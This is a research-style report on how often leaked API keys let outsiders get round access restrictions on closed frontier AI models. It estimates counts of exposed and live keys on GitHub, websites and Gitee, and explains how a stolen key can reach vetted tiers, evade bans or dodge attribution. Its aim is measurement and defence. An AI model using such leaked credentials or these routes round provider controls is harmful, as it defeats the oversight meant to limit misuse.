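# How often leaked API keys undermine access restrictions on frontier AI models

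## What an API key is and what access restrictions are meant to do

An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request to an online service to identify the account making the request. (API stands for application programming interface, the set of rules for how one program makes requests to another.) Companies such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, sell access to their AI models through APIs. They keep each model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run it, on servers they control. Outsiders send text in and get text back. API gating means limiting who can use a model, and how, by keeping its weights private and serving it only through a controlled interface. The companies rely on it most for the models they consider most dangerous. But API keys leak in large numbers, and anyone who obtains a working key can send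 requests as though they owned the account.

### What happens when a program calls a model

Suppose a small firm builds a tool that summarises contracts. Someone at the firm opens an account with a model provider, registers a payment card and creates a key on the provider's website. The tool then runs unattended. Each time a customer uploads a contract, the tool sends the provider the contract, an instruction, the name of a model and the key. The provider's server uses the key to find the firm's account and checks that the account may use that model and is within its limits. It then runs the model, returns the answer and adds the cost to the firm's bill. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word. Prices for one restricted model start at $8 per million tokens sent in and $40 per million sent back, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

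Providers bill API use to an organization, meaning the customer, and usually to a subdivision that the customer has set up. OpenAI's *API Overview* calls these subdivisions "projects", and Anthropic calls them "workspaces". Providers also attach permissions to them, so two keys from the same firm can give access to different models.

Nothing in this exchange proves who sent the request. Engineers call this kind of secret a bearer credential. Under the standard definition in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), anyone who possesses a bearer token can use it in every way that any other possessor can, without showing that they also hold a cryptographic key. Jones and Hardt designed their method mainly for login tokens, but it covers tokens from any source, and both OpenAI and Anthropic use it for API keys. According to Anthropic's *Authentication*, a request made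 with an employee's personal key carries that employee's roles and permissions. The server can distinguish a thief's request from the owner's only by circumstantial signs, such as the internet address it comes from or an odd pattern of use.

Like an API key, a password works for anyone who has it, so many services also require a second factor, such as a code from a phone or a small physical device. OpenAI requires individuals who want its models to refuse less often in cybersecurity work to register a hardware security key. This device holds a login secret that nobody can copy off it, so a thief who learns the password still can't log in. A program that runs unattended, such as an overnight contract-summarising tool, has nobody to tap a device. For programs, OpenAI's cybersecurity access depends on which project the API key belongs to.

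A key's owner can limit how long it works or revoke (disable) it. Anthropic lets customers choose an expiry when they create a key, from three hours up to "never". At OpenAI, revocation takes effect within a few seconds. Deleting the web page or file that showed the key does not disable the key.

Some cloud credentials also give access to language models. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computers, storage and databases, and one AWS access key can open many of its services, including Claude models, subject to permissions that the customer sets. AWS's *Making requests* includes an example of a program calling Claude with an ordinary AWS access key. That key is not strictly a bearer credential, because the program uses it to compute a signature and never sends the secret part, but a thief who has copied the secret can compute the signature too. AWS also offers a simpler key for Claude that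 is sent as a bearer token. Cloud credentials make leaks of model access harder to count. A leaked OpenAI key is plainly a key to language models, but the text of a leaked AWS key doesn't show whether the account behind it can reach one.

### What gating is supposed to achieve

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), an early statement of the safety case for restricting access, proposed that developers of risky AI systems offer "controlled, arm's length interactions" with them instead of handing over the software. This is meant to stop people from using a system harmfully, whether deliberately or not, and from getting around those limits by altering the system or building their own copy. Shevlane called measures for the first aim "use controls" and measures for the second "modification and reproduction controls". He argued that use controls do little on their own, because anyone with a copy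 of the weights can retrain the model to remove its built-in limits.

Shevlane criticized the practice of publishing part of a model and holding back the rest. Microsoft researchers had built a chatbot, DialoGPT, whose replies were often offensive, so they released it without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users couldn't get replies from it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them the whole chatbot. Shevlane argued that no partial disclosure lets people do only the beneficial things. Developers also can't take information back once they release it, and recipients pass it on. With a hosted model, the developer can watch how people use it, change the rules and shut out those who break them. Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI offered through an API in 2020, partly for commercial reasons and partly because it feared mass-produced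 disinformation. OpenAI approved users, banned some uses outright and judged others case by case.

Shevlane likened this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. The comparison also fits the scheme's weakness, because a keycard works for whoever carries it. An API key is information, so people can share or lose it, as he complained of information in general. But the provider can cancel a key, so his other complaint doesn't apply. A stolen key also doesn't give the thief a copy of the weights, so the thief can't run the model independently and remove its limits. Any damage from leaked keys is therefore mainly to use controls.

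Providers now sell most of their models to nearly anyone with a payment card but keep particular models or abilities for customers they have vetted. For example, Anthropic had called Mythos, a model for finding security flaws, too dangerous for the general public, and about 200 organizations had access to it by early June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Mythos took 31 minutes to write a working attack on an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. In June, Anthropic also released Fable, a public counterpart with safeguards that block or weaken it in risky areas.

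In the current generation, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model, to which Anthropic applies different safeguards. Vetted customers therefore use the same model as the public, but with some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic decides account by account who gets that access.

Gating also lets a provider withdraw a model after release, which a developer cannot do once it has published the weights. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, and it announced the same day that it was removing both models for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company cut off Americans too in order to comply, presumably because an account is poor evidence of its users' nationality. Anthropic disputed the order and later restored access.

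### The restrictions inside the bundle

Access gating combines eight restrictions: identity checks, payment, location rules, rate limits, logging, bans, safeguards and vetted tiers. Some of these remain much more effective than others after a key is stolen.

Access restrictions start with identity checks. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a customer who wants certain models or features may have to photograph a physical government ID, take a selfie or submit business registration papers. One person can verify only one account or organization, and the approval belongs to the account. Payment ties the account to a card or a bank and makes heavier use cost more. It gives the customer limited protection, since under OpenAI's *Spend limits* an alert only sends a notice while requests continue, and a hard limit is needed to make further requests fail. Location rules exclude whole countries.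 Under OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, using the services from an unlisted country can get an account blocked or suspended, and OpenAI also blocks customers whose payment method comes from outside the listed countries.

Rate limits cap how many requests or tokens an account can send in a minute or a day. OpenAI says it uses them to prevent abuse, keep access fair for other customers, and manage the load on its servers. It sets the limits per organization and project, not per user, and raises them automatically as the organization's total spending grows. Someone using a key from a long-standing heavy customer can therefore send far more traffic than someone using a key from a new account.

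Providers use logs to investigate how accounts are used, and can ban an account based on what they find. By default, OpenAI keeps prompts, answers and the results of its automatic classifiers for up to 30 days, though approved customers can have their content left out. If suspicious cybersecurity traffic passes a threshold, OpenAI may suspend the entire organization from the models concerned. If the customer labels each request with an identifier for the end user, OpenAI can suspend only that user instead. Similarly, for requests about biology and chemistry, OpenAI can block the identifier, and the whole organization can lose access after repeated violations.

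Safeguards are the provider's own checks on requests and answers, such as training the model to refuse and running misuse classifiers alongside it. They apply regardless of who sends the request. Anthropic said testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across the board, but that someone would probably find one eventually. It aimed to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to use monitoring to catch and shut down the ones that worked. The safeguards therefore depend partly on logs and bans, which work best when the account belongs to the person misusing it.

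A stolen key could matter most when it gives access to a tier reserved for vetted users. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three such tiers, covering defensive work, authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems, and testing of critical infrastructure such as power grids. Applicants prove who they are and describe their work, and those applying to the upper tiers also submit evidence such as professional certifications. OpenAI runs a similar scheme called Daybreak, which requires further approval for its most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber.

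Both schemes vet people and organizations, but they grant the permission to a project or, according to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, to a workspace and the API traffic that comes from it. If an ordinary key were enough to use that workspace, anyone who found the key would have the same permission. The providers evidently recognize this problem and restrict the use of keys. Anthropic's two upper tiers require API keys to be off, and its defensive tier accepts keys that expire within seven days, but only through December 15, 2026. OpenAI still lets programs reach GPT-6 Cyber with a key, but only from internet addresses that the customer has registered in advance.

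### What it means to undermine a restriction

People who say leaked keys undermine access restrictions can mean any of three things, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

Undermining access restrictions may mean using a model without paying, which bills and usage records can show. If anyone can buy access to the model, a thief who runs up a huge bill has stolen money and computing time, but the theft matters little for AI safety.

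A leaked API key may let someone use a model without being identifiable. The provider's logs then point to the key's owner, who also bears any ban. Judging how well the thief is hidden takes evidence about what else the provider could learn from the traffic and how easily the thief could have opened an account under a false name. The owner's bill doesn't provide that evidence.

Undermining access restrictions may also mean that a leaked key gives someone a capability that was closed to them. Restrictions exist to prevent this failure, but it is the hardest to show, because one has to know what the key's account could access and what its new holder could have obtained anyway. An ordinary key is enough for someone who is in an excluded country or has been banned by the provider. Most other people would need a privileged key, which gives access to an unreleased or restricted model or to a model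 with some safeguards switched off. Estimating how often this happens from a count of leaked keys therefore requires knowing how many of them are privileged.

One successful bypass is not enough to show that an access restriction is useless. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that its vetting measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse", and claims only that they reduce the risk in combination with its other safeguards. Assessing the effect of leaks therefore requires knowing how often they defeat restrictions, and which ones.

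Estimating how often leaked keys defeat an access restriction, and choosing measures to make that rarer, requires several steps. The first is to count the exposed keys (those that have appeared where outsiders can read them) and find how many are live (still accepted by the provider). The next is to compare how quickly strangers try a key with how quickly its owner or the provider revokes it. The last is to examine what thieves have done with the keys they got and what each kind of key unlocks.

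## Counting keys exposed on GitHub

GitHub is the most popular website for storing and sharing code. Developers keep each project in a repository, which holds the project's files and their earlier versions. Anyone can read a public repository. Keys usually end up there by accident, when a developer pastes a key into a program to make it run and then uploads the program without removing the key.

Published counts of the secrets on GitHub (API keys, passwords and other credentials) range from about a hundred thousand to tens of millions, and much of the difference comes from how people count. The relevant number for AI safety is the much smaller count of live keys to closed frontier models, the most capable of the models whose weights their makers keep private. The best-known scans don't give that number directly, so it has to be estimated from their totals.

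### How a scan works

Secret scanning is the automated search of code or web pages for strings that look like credentials. It works best on keys with a fixed form. Some providers begin every key with the same few characters, so software can spot one without analyzing the code around it. Meli, McNiece and Reaves created ten sets of credentials for each service they studied in *How Bad Can It Git?* (2019) to check whether its keys had a fixed form. Keys from 11 platforms did, including Google, Amazon and Twitter. They left out passwords because a password can be almost any string.

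The count depends heavily on the choice of patterns. When Meli and colleagues ran an existing scanner on the secrets in their larger dataset, it detected only about 25% of them. Loose patterns overcount. *Revisiting Third-Party Library Detection* (2025) reports 829,580 leaked secrets in 682 Android projects, or more than 1,200 per project. Most of those are unlikely to have been separate working credentials.

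Providers generate keys at random, so the scanner next discards matches that don't look random. One measure is Shannon entropy, the average amount of information in each character of a string:

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the share of the string's characters that are x. A string of one repeated letter scores 0, and a string made of 16 different characters in equal numbers scores 4. Meli and colleagues dropped any match whose entropy was more than three standard deviations from the average for its type of key. They also dropped matches that contained a common English word of five or more letters, or a simple run of four or more characters, such as XXXX. These tests mostly catch placeholders, the dummy keys that people put in instructions to show where the real one goes.

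Placeholders hardly matter when the search patterns are strict. The filters removed under 1% of the distinct strings that Meli and colleagues had matched. Placeholders matter more in a looser search. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) searched people's messages to a chatbot for secrets, and a manual check of 209 suspect conversations found real secrets in only 111.

Duplicates also inflate the count, because developers copy the same key into several files and other people copy their projects. Meli and colleagues' search of new uploads produced 403,258 matches but only 134,887 distinct strings, so counting every match would have roughly tripled the total.

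A scanner can check whether the provider accepts the key by sending a harmless request, such as one that asks only which account the key belongs to. Meli and colleagues decided against this because even a harmless request might cost the owner money or use up an allowance. They call a secret "valid" if it has the right form and looks random, whereas scanning companies now use the word for a credential that works.

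The count also depends on when the scan tests the keys. Owners revoke many keys within days of their appearing. A scan that tests keys a year later will miss these, even though a thief could have used them before they were revoked, while a scan that tests keys as they appear will include them.

### The founding study

From October 2017 to April 2018, nearly six months, Meli and colleagues queried GitHub's search service for newly uploaded files. They also searched an April 2018 snapshot of 3.4 million repositories with open-source licences, about 13% of all public repositories. Only 3.5% of the secrets they found appeared in both sources.

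After filtering, the researchers had 133,934 distinct secrets from the search and 73,079 from the snapshot. The search found a median of 1,793 distinct candidates a day. To check how many secrets had been exposed by mistake, the researchers examined the files and projects containing a sample of 240, half of them Amazon keys and half cryptographic private keys. They estimated that 94% of the API keys in the full collection were sensitive, meaning that the owner had exposed them unintentionally and was at risk if someone found them.

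The researchers also measured how much time a developer has to correct the mistake. They uploaded a known string once a minute for 24 hours and timed how long GitHub's search took to show it. The median was 20 seconds and the longest wait was a little over four minutes. An outsider could have found a key that soon in 2018, but the test did not measure how soon anyone would have tried to use it.

Most developers left the secrets in place. About 6% of the secrets disappeared within an hour of discovery, 12% within a day and 19% within 16 days. None of the developers who deleted a secret but kept the repository rewrote the project's history to remove it, so anyone could still read it there.

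These removal rates show that many secrets remained visible, but Meli and colleagues had no way to tell whether the owners had already revoked them. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) incorrectly cites the study as showing that many secrets "remained valid long after commit" (a commit is a saved set of changes to a project).

The study covered 11 platforms, none of which sold language models, and it predates OpenAI's API for GPT-3. It is good evidence that developers leak keys constantly and seldom clean up, but it doesn't show how many model keys are exposed today.

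### GitGuardian's figures for 2025

The most widely quoted numbers now come from GitGuardian, a company that continuously scans public GitHub commits. Its *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28.65 million new secrets in public commits in 2025, up 34% from 2024. GitGuardian sells scanning software and benefits from large numbers, so its counting rules deserve attention.

The total covers every kind of credential, including database passwords and private keys. For patterns that often produce false matches, GitGuardian counts a secret only if it judges the first occurrence to be valid. It skips that check for keys with a distinctive prefix or structure. Keys to several big model providers have distinctive prefixes, so the count for those providers probably includes keys that no longer worked when GitGuardian found them. Kenney and colleagues call the figure "a vendor measurement,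 not a census" and note that detecting a secret does not establish that it was live.

Better filtering can also change the counts for past years. Kenney and colleagues give GitGuardian's original total for 2024 as 23.77 million, and the 2025 total is only about 21% higher than that. A 34% rise implies that GitGuardian now puts 2024 at around 21.4 million. The company says it reprocessed its data back to 2021 with an improved filter for false matches, which seems to have removed about a tenth of the secrets in the original 2024 count.

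The number of public commits rose by 43% in 2025, to 1.94 billion. The number of leaked secrets grew more slowly, so developers did not become more careless.

Within the total, GitGuardian counted 1,275,105 secrets for AI services, up 81%. This count is a poor basis for arguments about access to AI models, though it is the figure most likely to be cited in them. GitGuardian also says that AI accounts for 3.4% of the secrets it can tie to a specific service, which would be about 540,000 by its other figures. GitGuardian doesn't reconcile the two numbers. Some of the growth may also come from better detection, since GitGuardian added many AI-specific patterns in 2025 and now recognizes keys it would previously have classed as generic.

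A bigger problem is that the total for AI services may include many keys that don't give access to restricted models. GitGuardian found 113,000 keys for DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. Anyone can download those models, so a stolen DeepSeek key saves the thief money without giving access to anything restricted. In a companion article, GitGuardian reports more than 130,000 leaks of keys for Hugging Face, a site that mainly hosts models with public weights. If both figures are part of the AI total, they make up 19% of it.

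Other keys belong to the services that developers build around a model. Leaks of keys for AI infrastructure, such as search tools and software that links models together, grew five times as fast as leaks of keys for the main model providers. GitGuardian also connects AI projects with the more than 248,600 leaks it found for Supabase, a database service. A stolen Supabase key may expose a company's customer records, but it doesn't affect who can use a frontier model.

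GitGuardian's most useful figure for this report covers a small subset of leaks, the secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect language models to outside tools and data. Many setup guides tell users to put their keys directly in these files. GitGuardian found 24,008 distinct secrets in such files on public GitHub in 2025 and confirmed that 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked when it detected them. Few of these secrets seem to have been for closed models. The most common types were Google API keys (19.2%), logins for PostgreSQL databases (14%), and keys for the web search and retrieval services Firecrawl, Perplexity and Brave Search (11% to 12% each).

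### Whether AI coding tools leak more keys

GitGuardian also found that 3.2% of commits naming Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as a co-author leaked a secret in 2025, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes this as AI coding tools doubling the rate of leaks.

The comparison doesn't show that the tool caused the difference. From April onward, Claude Code commits were about twice as long as human ones, and longer commits have more lines that could contain a key. The Claude Code rate peaked at 31 secrets per thousand commits in August, then fell to 13 by December, matching the human rate. GitGuardian points out that the decline coincided with the release of a new Claude model in late September. But human and AI-assisted commits were also similar in length by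 the end of the year, so shorter commits could explain some of the decline.

Claude Code had little effect on the 2025 total, because it accounted for 0.4% of the commits that GitGuardian scanned and 0.9% of the leaks. But its use grew from 22 commits in January to 2.16 million in December. If coding agents keep spreading and leak keys at the same rate as humans, they will increase the number of exposed keys by producing more code.

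### Leaks at AI companies

A leak at an AI developer could be more serious than one at an ordinary customer, because the developer's staff may have keys to models that nobody outside can use. For its *Exposure Report*, the cloud security company Wiz looked for secrets leaked on GitHub by companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies. Excluding the few with no GitHub presence, 65% of the companies had leaked a verified secret.

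Wiz deliberately searched deeply, looking through old versions and deleted copies of code and the personal projects of people it had linked to each company. One of the companies with a leak had no public repositories of its own. Like GitGuardian, Wiz has a commercial interest in the subject. *Secrets Found. Owners Identified. Issues Fixed* (Sukonik and Ghalleb, 2025) advertises Wiz's product for finding and fixing exposed secrets.

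The 65% is a share of companies, so a company with one leaked credential counts as much as one with hundreds. It also covers secrets of any kind. The most common serious ones included keys for Weights & Biases, which developers use to track training runs, and ElevenLabs, which generates speech. Wiz doesn't say how many companies leaked a key to a frontier model.

Wiz describes an unnamed company where a leaked Hugging Face token gave access to about 1,000 private models. Employees there had also leaked keys that exposed the training data for many private models. Unlike an ordinary API key, a token that opens a private model's files may let a thief copy the weights. Almost half of Wiz's attempts to warn companies failed to reach them or got no reply.

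### Counts by provider, and newer figures from 2026

Figures for the main closed-model providers are patchy, and they measure different things.

*Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) cites an earlier average of 46,000 leaked OpenAI keys a month, after a 1,212-fold increase. Cyble, another security company, reports in *When AI Secrets Go Public* (2026) that ChatGPT API keys appeared in more than 5,000 GitHub repositories and on about 3,000 websites. Cyble counted the places where keys appeared, which doesn't show how many keys worked.

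GitGuardian counted 6,273 leaks of xAI keys in 2025, up 555%. It reports that leaks of Anthropic's Claude keys rose by 220%, but gives no count. Growth rates like these need care because GitGuardian's own figures can conflict. The increase in leaks of Brave Search keys is 1,255% in its full report but 135% in its companion article.

Google's keys are hard to count because a key that opens Gemini, Google's language model, has the same form as a key for Google Maps, and developers are supposed to put Maps keys in public web pages. A pattern search can't distinguish the two. Their uses can also overlap, because a Google key without restrictions works with every Google service that accepts such keys.

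The largest recent test of live credentials narrows the possibilities but doesn't solve this problem. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) describes a search of an August 2025 copy of 224 million public repositories, assembled for training language models. In July 2026, the researchers tried each credential they found against the service that had issued it, and 543,699 still worked. Those had appeared in 1,103,438 places, about two each. Truffle Security sells scanning software too, but a count of credentials that worked on a stated date is much harder to inflate than a count of matches.

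The three largest groups were 69,041 Google Cloud credentials, 51,067 database logins and 33,343 Google API keys. Every other type was less common, so the search must have found fewer than 33,343 live keys each for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It left out earlier versions of files, so it would have missed keys that developers had deleted but not revoked.

A smaller test has figures for individual AI providers. According to The Hacker News' *26,400 Valid Cloud and AI Credentials Found Exposed in Public Gitee Repositories* (2026), the independent researcher Ben Zimmermann scanned 7.25 million repositories and their history on Gitee, a Chinese equivalent of GitHub. He found 26,400 distinct credentials that worked, including 3,170 for DeepSeek, 1,489 for the Chinese AI company Zhipu and 1,348 (about 5%) for OpenAI. OpenAI's share could well be different on GitHub, where developers use American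 services more and GitHub reports some leaked keys to the companies that issued them.

The online dashboard *AI Leak Watch*, by dan_l21, reports 435,608 AI keys on GitHub. This figure is the total number of results from searching GitHub for the prefixes of AI providers' keys. According to the dashboard's notes, the results can include examples, revoked keys and false matches, so the figure shouldn't be used as a count of leaked keys.

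### Why "64% still work" does not apply to model keys

When GitGuardian retested credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and just over 64% in January 2026. People often cite this result to show that leaked keys stay dangerous for years.

GitGuardian's summary shortens this to "64% of secrets leaked in 2022", which is a much stronger claim, because the test covered only credentials that GitGuardian had already confirmed as working. If 8.8% of the secrets leaked in 2022 had been working, as with the MCP files, 64% of those would be less than 6% of all the secrets leaked that year.

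The sample also predates the surge in leaked OpenAI keys, which came after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. The credentials that GitGuardian retested must therefore have been overwhelmingly for other things, such as databases and cloud accounts. Those can be hard to replace, because a company may have copied one password into dozens of programs and be afraid of breaking them, but a developer who leaks a model key can often create a new one. The owner of a model key also has a strong reason to investigate if a thief runs up a large bill, whereas someone can read a forgotten database for years without the owner noticing.

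Truffle Security's finding that the median live credential had been exposed for 784 days has a similar limitation. The median covers only credentials that still worked in July 2026, so it leaves out any key that its owner revoked after an hour or a month.

Some leaked model keys may well keep working for years, but only tests of model keys could show this, and the 64% figure doesn't come from such tests.

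### From raw matches to live keys

Suppose a scan of GitHub produces 100,000 raw matches for keys to AI services. The table uses the ratios in these studies to estimate roughly how many of them are live keys for closed frontier models, with a low and a high value at each step.

| Step | Low share kept | Left (low) | High share kept | Left (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove duplicates | 33% | 33,000 | 49% | 49,000 |
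| Remove placeholders | 53% | 18,000 | 99% | 49,000 |
| Keep only live keys | 8.8% | 1,600 | 15% | 7,300 |
| Keep only closed frontier models | 20% | 300 | 50% | 3,700 |

The low share for duplicates comes from Meli and colleagues, and the high share from Truffle Security. For placeholders, the low value is the 111 real cases out of 209 in *WildCode Revisited*, and the high value is what Meli and colleagues achieved with strict patterns. The low share of live keys is GitGuardian's figure for MCP files, and the high share is its figure for packaged software that companies had accidentally left open to the internet.

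The last step is mostly a guess. The 20% is rounded from Gitee, where OpenAI accounted for 22% of the live keys in the three largest groups for AI companies. The 50% is higher because GitHub's users may be more likely to have keys for American models.

So between 0.3% and 3.7% of the raw matches would be live keys to closed frontier models. That range is probably too narrow, because the share of credentials that are live varies by type, and an average for all types could be badly wrong for model keys. In the company systems that GitGuardian found open to the internet, the share ranged from 2% for one group of code-hosting credentials to 60% for one group of cloud credentials.

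GitGuardian has already filtered its 1,275,105 AI secrets, so only the last two steps apply to them. Those steps leave between 22,000 and 96,000 keys that were live at some point in 2025, or fewer if the total contains many duplicates. Truffle Security's count gives a second estimate. If OpenAI's share of live credentials were the same on GitHub as on Gitee, about 28,000 of the 543,699 would be OpenAI keys, just under the ceiling of 33,343. Both estimates are crude, but they make it likely that public GitHub contains thousands or tens of thousands of live keys to closed frontier models, and unlikely that it contains anywhere near the million or so that a headline about AI secrets might suggest.

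The estimate leaves out keys that give indirect access to the same models, such as some AWS keys. A key for OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, may give access to several closed ones. GitGuardian reports that leaks of OpenRouter keys rose by 4,661% in 2025.

GitGuardian's count of 6,273 leaks also gives every key the same weight, regardless of what the key gives access to. In 2025 a member of xAI's technical staff exposed a key in a GitHub repository. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that the key gave access to private language models, apparently custom-made to work with internal data from Musk's companies, including SpaceX and Tesla.

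## Counting keys exposed on websites, in software packages and on AI gateways

Scans of GitHub miss keys that developers publish only on their company's website and keys stolen from companies that have never published any. Researchers have counted the keys on websites fairly carefully and found hundreds of working OpenAI keys, far fewer than GitHub probably holds. Counts of stolen keys are much rougher, but those keys may matter more because many come from companies that store model keys for themselves or their customers.

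### How keys get into web pages

Part of a website's code runs on the company's server, where visitors can't see it. Each visitor's browser downloads and runs the rest, so any visitor can read it, which is why a key should stay on the server. If the site has a chatbot, for example, the browser should send the visitor's question to the company's server, which adds the key and forwards the question to the model provider.

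Keys often end up in the code a website sends to browsers when a developer prepares the site for publication. Careful developers store a key separately and refer to it in their code by the name of a setting. A build tool then combines many scripts into a few large files, called bundles, that load faster. If the developer has misconfigured the tool, it replaces the setting's name with the key itself, so everyone who visits the site downloads the key even though it isn't in the repository's code.

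*Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) measured how often keys reach the public this way. It used a public archive that records everything a browser loads when it opens a page, including scripts that arrive after the page itself. The September 2025 edition covered the home pages of roughly 10 million websites. JavaScript, the main language of browser code, accounted for 84% of the exposures, and 62% of the JavaScript exposures were in bundles. A search of only the page as the server first sent it would have found 5% of the exposures.

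The researchers conclude that scanning source code misses most keys on websites. That is plausible given how bundling works, but they didn't check whether the same keys were on GitHub, so the two counts may overlap.

They also asked the owners what had caused the exposure, and 40 gave a cause. Eight blamed bundling, while others had left a key in place after a test or confused a private key with one meant to be public. About 70% of the explanations described an accident, and in the other 30% the site was actually using the key in the browser. One developer had scrambled the keys so that scanners wouldn't flag them.

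### The 181 working OpenAI keys

Demir and colleagues found strings resembling 557 types of credential but tested only those for 14 services, chosen because misuse of their keys could do serious damage. OpenAI was the only one of the 14 that mainly sells AI models. The researchers tested each candidate key with a harmless request.

Only 1,748 of about 2 million candidates worked. That 0.09% rate is almost useless for judging keys, because about 98% of the rejected strings merely resembled GitHub credentials. OpenAI's keys have a more distinctive form, and 181 of the 1,037 OpenAI candidates worked, or roughly one in six. Those 181 keys appeared on 256 sites.

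Demir and colleagues believe most of the other 856 were real keys that their owners had revoked or replaced. They may be right, but a refused request looks the same whether the key was revoked or made up. The share of keys that worked is a little higher than the 8.8% to 15% that GitGuardian found for mixed collections of secrets, so a GitHub estimate based on those figures could be slightly low. But GitHub reports some leaked keys to the companies that issued them, which should make working keys rarer there than on websites.

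A second search of the web gives a similarly small number. The security researcher Silas Cutler runs KeyDrop, which looks for exposed keys across the internet and reports them to the companies that issued them. According to Consumer Reports' *KeyDrop Scans The Web for Publicly Exposed API Keys*, KeyDrop had recorded OpenAI keys 4,700 times by September 2025, but only 103 were distinct, so each had turned up about 46 times on average.

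Neither search is complete. Demir and colleagues looked only at home pages, and their scanner would have missed keys that a site stores in pieces and reassembles in the browser. They also didn't test keys for Anthropic, xAI or Google's Gemini. But even if the web held ten times as many working OpenAI keys as they found, the total would be under 2,000, compared with the rough estimate of 28,000 for GitHub.

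Keys also leak through mobile apps, browser extensions and container images, which are packaged copies of a program with everything it needs to run. Consumer Reports describes how a developer who means to package only a site's web pages can copy the whole project folder, including the file with the keys. These leaks must add something to the total, but counts that lump every kind of secret together don't show how many of the leaked keys are for AI models.

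### How long keys stay on websites

Demir and colleagues searched nine snapshots of the archive, going back as far as five years, to find out how long the working keys had been public. The average exposure was 12 months. The longest was 60 months, the most the method could detect. Only about 10% of the keys disappeared in the first month.

The 12-month average has two opposing biases. The researchers traced only keys that still worked in September 2025, which makes the average too long because it leaves out every key that an owner had noticed and revoked quickly. But many of the keys were still on their sites when the study ended, so their full exposure will be longer than the researchers could measure.

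The average also covers all 14 services, so it isn't a reliable figure for OpenAI alone. OpenAI keys were exposed for less time than most, partly because few websites had a reason to use one before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

### What owners did when researchers warned them

The researchers then emailed 2,435 site owners and outside suppliers, telling them where the key was and advising them to remove it from the site and revoke it. More than half of the 9,746 emails bounced, but 71% of the recipients received at least one. For two weeks the researchers checked daily whether each key was still on the site and whether the service still accepted it, and they checked once more after about six months.

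| | Before the emails | After 14 days | After 172 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposures still on websites | 1,405 | 706 | 1,019 |
| Keys that still worked | 1,175 | 865 | 660 |

(The two rows start from different totals, probably because three of the services blocked some of the researchers' checks.)

Owners removed half of the exposures within two weeks but revoked only about 26% of the keys. After six months, 56% of the keys still worked.

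Removing a key from a web page stops new visitors from reading it there, but anyone who has already copied it can keep using it until it is revoked. This is because the provider's server checks whether the key is valid, not whether it is still on the page. Archives and caches also keep old versions of pages, which is how Demir and colleagues could find keys in pages several years old.

OpenAI's customers cut the exposures on their sites from 153 to 44 by the end of the second week, a 71% drop and the largest for any service. But OpenAI was among the services whose customers often removed keys without revoking them, so the drop is a poor measure of how many OpenAI keys stopped working.

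The researchers suggest that some owners thought removing a key was enough, that some keys were no longer in use or could do little harm, and that some owners used the same key in several places. Revoking such a key breaks every program that depends on it until someone installs a new one.

The 26% may overstate the owners' response. AWS customers revoked 122 keys, or 55% of theirs, and the share falls to about 20% when AWS keys are excluded. The researchers had also contacted Amazon and other large providers, which may have disabled some keys themselves. It is hard to say how many keys the owners would have revoked without an email. Removals can be roughly compared with the normal rate, since only about 10% of keys usually disappeared in a month.

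The number of exposures rose again between the second week and the sixth month. Demir and colleagues attribute this to accidents, because owners were still revoking keys during that period. A company that deletes a key from its site without changing its build tool could easily publish the next key in the same way.

### How old Google Maps keys came to open Gemini

The owners in that study had published something they should have kept secret. Thousands of Google's customers, however, published keys because Google told them to, and those keys later gave access to a language model.

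For more than a decade, Google gave customers one kind of API key for services such as Maps. The key told Google which customer's project to bill, and it wasn't meant to prove anyone's identity. Google's instructions for Maps told developers to paste it straight into their web pages. Then Google released Gemini and let the same kind of key open it. Leon, in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, traces how a harmless key became a sensitive one:

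1. A developer creates a key for a map and puts it on the company's website. By default, the key works with every service that the project has switched on.
2. Months or years later, a colleague switches on Gemini for the same project, perhaps to try out an idea.
3. The map key now opens Gemini too. Google doesn't warn anyone that this has happened.

The person who published the key did nothing wrong, and the person who switched on Gemini may not have known the key existed. Scanning the company's code when the key was published wouldn't have helped, because the key was harmless then.

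Leon and his colleagues at Truffle Security searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and found 2,863 live Google keys that Gemini accepted. The keys' owners included large financial institutions, security companies and recruitment firms. The total is about 16 times the number of working OpenAI keys that Demir and colleagues found, although the two searches used different archives and methods.

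The list also included Google, which had displayed a key on one of its product websites since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. When the researchers tested the key, the API accepted it and returned a list of available models. Leon describes this as access to Google's internal Gemini but doesn't report that any of the models returned were unreleased. An unreleased model would have meant that the publicly exposed key gave privileged access.

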